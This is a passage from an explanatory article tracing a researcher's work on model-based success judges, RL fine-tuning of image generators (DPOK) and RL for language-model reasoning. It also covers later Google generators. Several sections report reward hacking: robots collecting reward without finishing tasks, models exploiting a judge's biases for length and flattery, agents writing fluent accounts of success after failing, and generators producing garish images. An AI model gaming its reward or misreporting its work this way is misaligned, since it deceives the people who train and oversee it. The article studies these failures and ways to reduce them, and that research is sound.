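Flamingo handled a new camera angle much better than the specialised detectors did. Extra objects barely affected it, but the specialised detectors were still more accurate at judging removal, where Flamingo had been weaker from the start. Du and colleagues think it was weaker there because there was five times as much training data for insertion as for removal.

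The third test used first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs such as washing dishes. Flamingo scored 99% on the videos it had trained on but 62% on new ones, so it had learned little about what success looks like in general.

The researchers also checked whether Flamingo's judgements were good enough to train a robot. They kept the human demonstrations that Flamingo classed as successful and trained the robot to imitate them. When trained on Flamingo's selection, the robot inserted the large gear 30% of the time, compared with 33% when trained on the specialised detector's selection. This is an easier test of a judge than RL, because the robot only copied people and could not discover behaviour that Flamingo would wrongly class as successful. The researchers call for more work on the effects of false positives before anyone uses such a detector as a reward.

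### Model judges today

Codex and Flamingo are now several generations old, and using models as judges has become routine. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games that can practise with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. Pretrained models played these two roles separately in ELLM and the success detectors. For the main round of RL, however, the team used tasks with a set way of verifying success. The team later collected five human ratings of each video to evaluate the agent on tasks that no program could easily check.

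Google also sells this kind of judgement as part of a robot controller. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that watches live video to detect spills, slips and other failures. It identifies important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It is much less reliable at judging how far along a task is, and picks the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time.

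Models like these can now judge a task without first needing thousands of labelled clips, but an agent trained on their judgements can still learn the wrong thing. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe Du's yes-or-no method as the simplest way to get a reward from a vision-language model. They tried a version of it using Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, without extra training. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up an object it was supposed to put somewhere else. In one simulated task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the robot learned to collect more and more reward without ever completing the task.

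False positives do so much damage because an agent early in training fails most of the time. Suppose a robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, and its judge approves every success but also 26% of failures. The robot will be rewarded for one success and about 26 failures, so about 96% of its rewards will be for failing. If some kinds of rewarded failure are easier to repeat than the task itself, RL will make the robot more likely to fail in those ways.

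Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the question. They gave a second model a few human demonstrations and the judge's mistakes, and it proposed more precise wording, such as saying that the mug must be fully under the coffee machine. On clips from one task, moving a can, the best wording cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of real successes, down from 100%. Balanced accuracy, the measure used to compare success detectors in 2023, therefore fell from about 87% to 84%, yet the robot trained with the new wording did better.

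The same thing happens when language models learn from other language models' scores. Having a judge model score each response against a list of criteria is, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a standard way to train models on tasks whose answers can't simply be checked. The researchers trained models this way on medical and science questions and had a stronger judge score the results too. Both judges' scores rose at first, then diverged as the models got better at satisfying the training judge but stopped writing better answers. Using a changing subset of the criteria at each step reduced the gap and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

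*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

J = r + B + ε,

where J is the judge's score, r is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. The biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own correctness. A model can raise its score by increasing r or B, and training on J alone gives it no reason to prefer r.

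Judges that read an agent's account of its own work can make a similar mistake, because an agent can fail and still write a fluent account of success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that crediting failures as successes matters more than how often the judge is right overall. Its method leaves the judge unchanged and improves the judge's written instructions, using a small set of attempts whose real outcomes are known. The judge can then assess new attempts without checking their outcomes, but someone still has to determine the outcomes of the first set.

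## How did her work move from agents to image and video generators?

Du began working on image generators as a doctoral student. Alongside her papers on games and robots, she co-wrote one that used RL to improve an image generator and two that used RL to improve reasoning in language models. None of the three became a chapter of her thesis. Like her work on agents, they involved taking a pretrained model, finding a way to score its output, and training it to score higher.

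### Making an image one action at a time

In early 2023, image generators often got colours and numbers wrong, or left out one of two objects in a prompt. Du and her co-authors, led by Kimin Lee, tried to fix this by learning a reward from human feedback. They then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The images matched their prompts better but often looked worse, with garish colours.

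Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried RL instead in *DPOK*. Du was the third author, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI funded her and Watkins. A group led by Kevin Black independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. DPOK treats each step as an action, in which the model takes the prompt and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner one. The model gets no reward until the image is finished, when it is scored by ImageReward, a model trained on people's assessments of images and their prompts. The steps are partly random, so the same prompt leads to different images with different scores. Training makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely.

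Training on the score alone could make the generator forget much of what it already does well. Fan and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where r(x) is the score of image x, p is the distribution of images from the trained generator, p_ref is the distribution from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the best possible distribution:

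p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

Each image's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the image's score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the original generator produces a correct image 10% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a wrong one 90% of the time, with a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, the correct image gets a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the wrong one keeps its weight of 0.9. The probability of a correct image rises to 0.74/1.64, or about 45%. If β is 0.1, the correct image's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability rises to over 99.9%.

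At β = 0.5, a generator that always produced the correct image would score lower than one that did so 45% of the time. Its penalty would be 0.5 × ln(10) ≈ 1.15, more than the whole reward of 1, so its total would be −0.15. The total is about 0.25 for the 45% solution and 0.1 for leaving the generator alone.

In practice, training only approximates this solution. Many different sequences of steps can lead to the same image, so the KL divergence between finished images is impractical to calculate. DPOK instead adds up the divergence at every step, and this sum is never smaller than the true divergence.

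### RL against supervised training

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with a supervised method similar to the one in Lee's paper, adding a KL penalty to the supervised method to make the comparison fairer. They trained separately on each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. The supervised method learned from 20,000 images made by the original generator. DPOK's reinforcement learning used the same number of images, but the generator made new ones as it improved.

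Both methods raised the ImageReward score, and RL raised it more on every prompt. Eight people compared sets of images without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred the RL images both for matching the prompt and for quality. A separate model that predicts how attractive people will find an image rated the supervised images below the RL images, and sometimes below the original generator's.

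RL also changed what the generator drew for an ambiguous prompt. Given "Four roses", the original model often drew whiskey, because Four Roses is a brand of bourbon. After training on that prompt, it drew flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Fan and colleagues then trained on many prompts at once, which took longer and needed more tuning. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 prompts, and from 0.13 to 0.58 with another set of 183. Predicted attractiveness hardly changed. These gains are weaker evidence than the human comparison, because the training was designed to raise the ImageReward score. However, the human comparison covered only the four single-prompt experiments.

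### When the score is wrong

Fan and colleagues also trained the generator on the green rabbit without the KL penalty. It could then produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the generator produces images that get high ImageReward scores but that people would not rate highly.

The formula for the best distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose the original generator makes a good image 10% of the time, a garish one 0.1% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. The reward model correctly scores the good image 1 and the wrong ones 0, but mistakenly scores the garish one 1.5.

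| Image | Reward | Original generator | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 10% | 44.6% | 40.2% |
| Garish | 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 59.7% |
| Wrong | 0 | 89.9% | 54.2% | under 0.1% |

The garish image stays rare under the stronger penalty but becomes the most common result under the weaker one, even though the reward model is wrong about only one image in a thousand from the original generator. A strong penalty also holds back useful changes, and here it leaves more than half the images wrong. Only a better reward model would allow those changes while limiting the damage. Fan and colleagues argue that thoroughly documenting the biases and failures of public reward models is critical, since many people may use them to train generators.

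### Reasoning in language models

At FAIR, Du worked on problems with much more reliable rewards. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so nobody has to train a model to predict what people will like.

In *A Study on Improving Reasoning in Language Models*, Du, Havrilla and colleagues (2023) tried to make smaller language models reason better. They compared several kinds of supervised training, RL, and training on the output of larger models, using maths and common-sense questions. Simple methods did surprisingly well. Repeatedly training a model on its own successful answers worked about as well as RL with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

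Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up in more detail. They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and compared three methods:

- **Expert iteration** samples 96 answers to each question, keeps the correct ones, removes duplicates and trains the original model on the rest. The improved model then produces the next batch.
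- **PPO** rewards the model with 1 for each correct final answer and adjusts it as it goes.
- **Return-conditioned RL** labels each step of a solution good or bad, according to how often it leads to a correct answer. At test time, the researchers ask the model for good steps.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, for models first trained on worked solutions. "One answer" is the share of problems the model gets right in a single attempt. "Any of 96" is the share it gets right at least once in 96 attempts.

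| Training | 7B: one answer | 7B: any of 96 | 13B: one answer | 13B: any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
| PPO | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |
| Return-conditioned RL | 45% | 73% | 51% | 83% |

Expert iteration did best, but the differences were small. More detailed rewards barely helped. Rewarding PPO for each step that matched the worked solution made it slightly worse, probably because this discouraged other ways of solving the problem.

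The last column for each model matters most for judging what RL taught it, because a model that has learned to solve new kinds of problem should succeed on problems it previously failed in all 96 attempts. Expert iteration raised the share of problems that the 7B model solved in at least one of 96 attempts from 72% to 80%, but much of that gap comes from too much earlier training on the worked solutions, which had made the model's answers less varied. With half as much of that training, the model solved 76% of problems in at least one of 96 attempts before RL, though only 36% in a single attempt. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that RL mostly made models more likely to give solutions they could already find, and that models did little exploration. They considered better exploration fundamental to further progress.

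The comparison here is with a model that has had a little supervised training. Without any, the 13B model solved only 27% of the problems in its attempts, and RL raised this to 83%, about what supervised training achieved. So RL could bring out a lot of ability without worked solutions, but it didn't improve the model much beyond what training on those solutions would have done.

These results also complicate DPOK's finding that RL beat a supervised method trained on a fixed set of images. Expert iteration is also largely supervised, but it collects new answers in each round, and it matched or beat PPO on most of the maths tests. Some of DPOK's advantage may therefore have come from using fresh images rather than from RL itself, but DPOK did not test a supervised method that collected new images in rounds. Havrilla and colleagues note, however, that earlier studies found PPO better than such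 methods when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and they suggest that PPO's limits on how far a model can drift help prevent reward hacking.

RL has since become a standard way to train language models for advanced mathematics and coding. By March 2025, Chen, Min and colleagues were describing larger RL runs as a central technique for models that reason at length before answering (*Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs*, 2025). The questions from Du's FAIR papers came up again that year. Weights & Biases' *New Studies Uncover Interesting Findings for Reasoning Models* describes a Salesforce study in which training only on successful answers rivalled more complex RL, and a Tsinghua University study that questioned whether RL improves reasoning at all. The FAIR experiments can't settle what RL does in today's models, because they used two small models and PPO reached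 its best results after only about 60,000 attempts.

### Imagen, Veo and Nano Banana

*Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) lists Du as a core contributor, defined as someone who had significant impact throughout the project. It also lists several of her earlier co-authors. Ksenia Konyushkova and Nando de Freitas, who worked with her on judging success from video, are core contributors too. Moonkyung Ryu, a co-author of "DPOK", is a contributor, and Anca Dragan is an adviser.

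Google DeepMind's *Veo 2* page lists Du as one of 38 people who made key research and engineering contributions to the video generator. The evidence that she worked on Nano Banana comes from her own home page, as of 1 May 2026.

Such lists don't show what each person did. The Imagen 3 report lists names alphabetically within each role and treats their contributions as equal. It mentions post-training only as part of safety measures, such as filtering and watermarking, and doesn't attribute that work to anyone. Du may have brought the methods of "DPOK" to Imagen, but neither the report nor her home page confirms it.

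The report gives much more detail about testing. For most questions, people chose between two images shown side by side, and the team collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people. Imagen 3 led the generators of the time on overall preference and on matching the prompt, while Midjourney v6 led on visual appeal. Imagen 3 was also the most accurate model tested at counting, but it drew the right number of objects only 58.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell by about 52 percentage points from prompts for one object to prompts for five.

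The team also checked whether automatic scores could replace human raters. CLIP, a common measure of how well an image matches its text, agreed with people on only 43% of 30 comparisons between generators, each scored as a win, a loss or a tie. A method that used Gemini to judge the match agreed on 80%, and most of its errors involved ties. That is accurate enough to help rank generators, but a score that ranks them well can still work poorly as a reward, as with the judges of robot tasks.

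### Google's generators in late 2026

Imagen 3 is no longer current, and Imagen itself has become less prominent. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* page still listed Imagen on 30 June 2026. By 10 November, the menu on the *Nano Banana* page did not, although it still listed Veo, alongside Gemini Omni, a newer model for creating "anything from anything". These menus don't establish that Google has retired Imagen, or show whether Du's own work has changed.

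Nano Banana, which Google builds on Gemini, creates and edits images. The Lite version came out at the end of June and can make an image in four seconds, according to Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026). Google also gave more developers access to Gemini Omni Flash, which makes short videos.

In November, Google moved its image editor, Google Pics, to Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports more realistic images, cleaner lettering and fewer unrequested edits. Such edits make it harder to design a reward for a generator that also edits images. For example, a generator asked to make a shirt blue in a family photograph might also smooth everyone's skin. A reward model like ImageReward, which scores only the finished image and the prompt, might rate the result more highly because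 of the smoothing. To penalise the smoothing, the reward would also have to compare the result with the original photograph.
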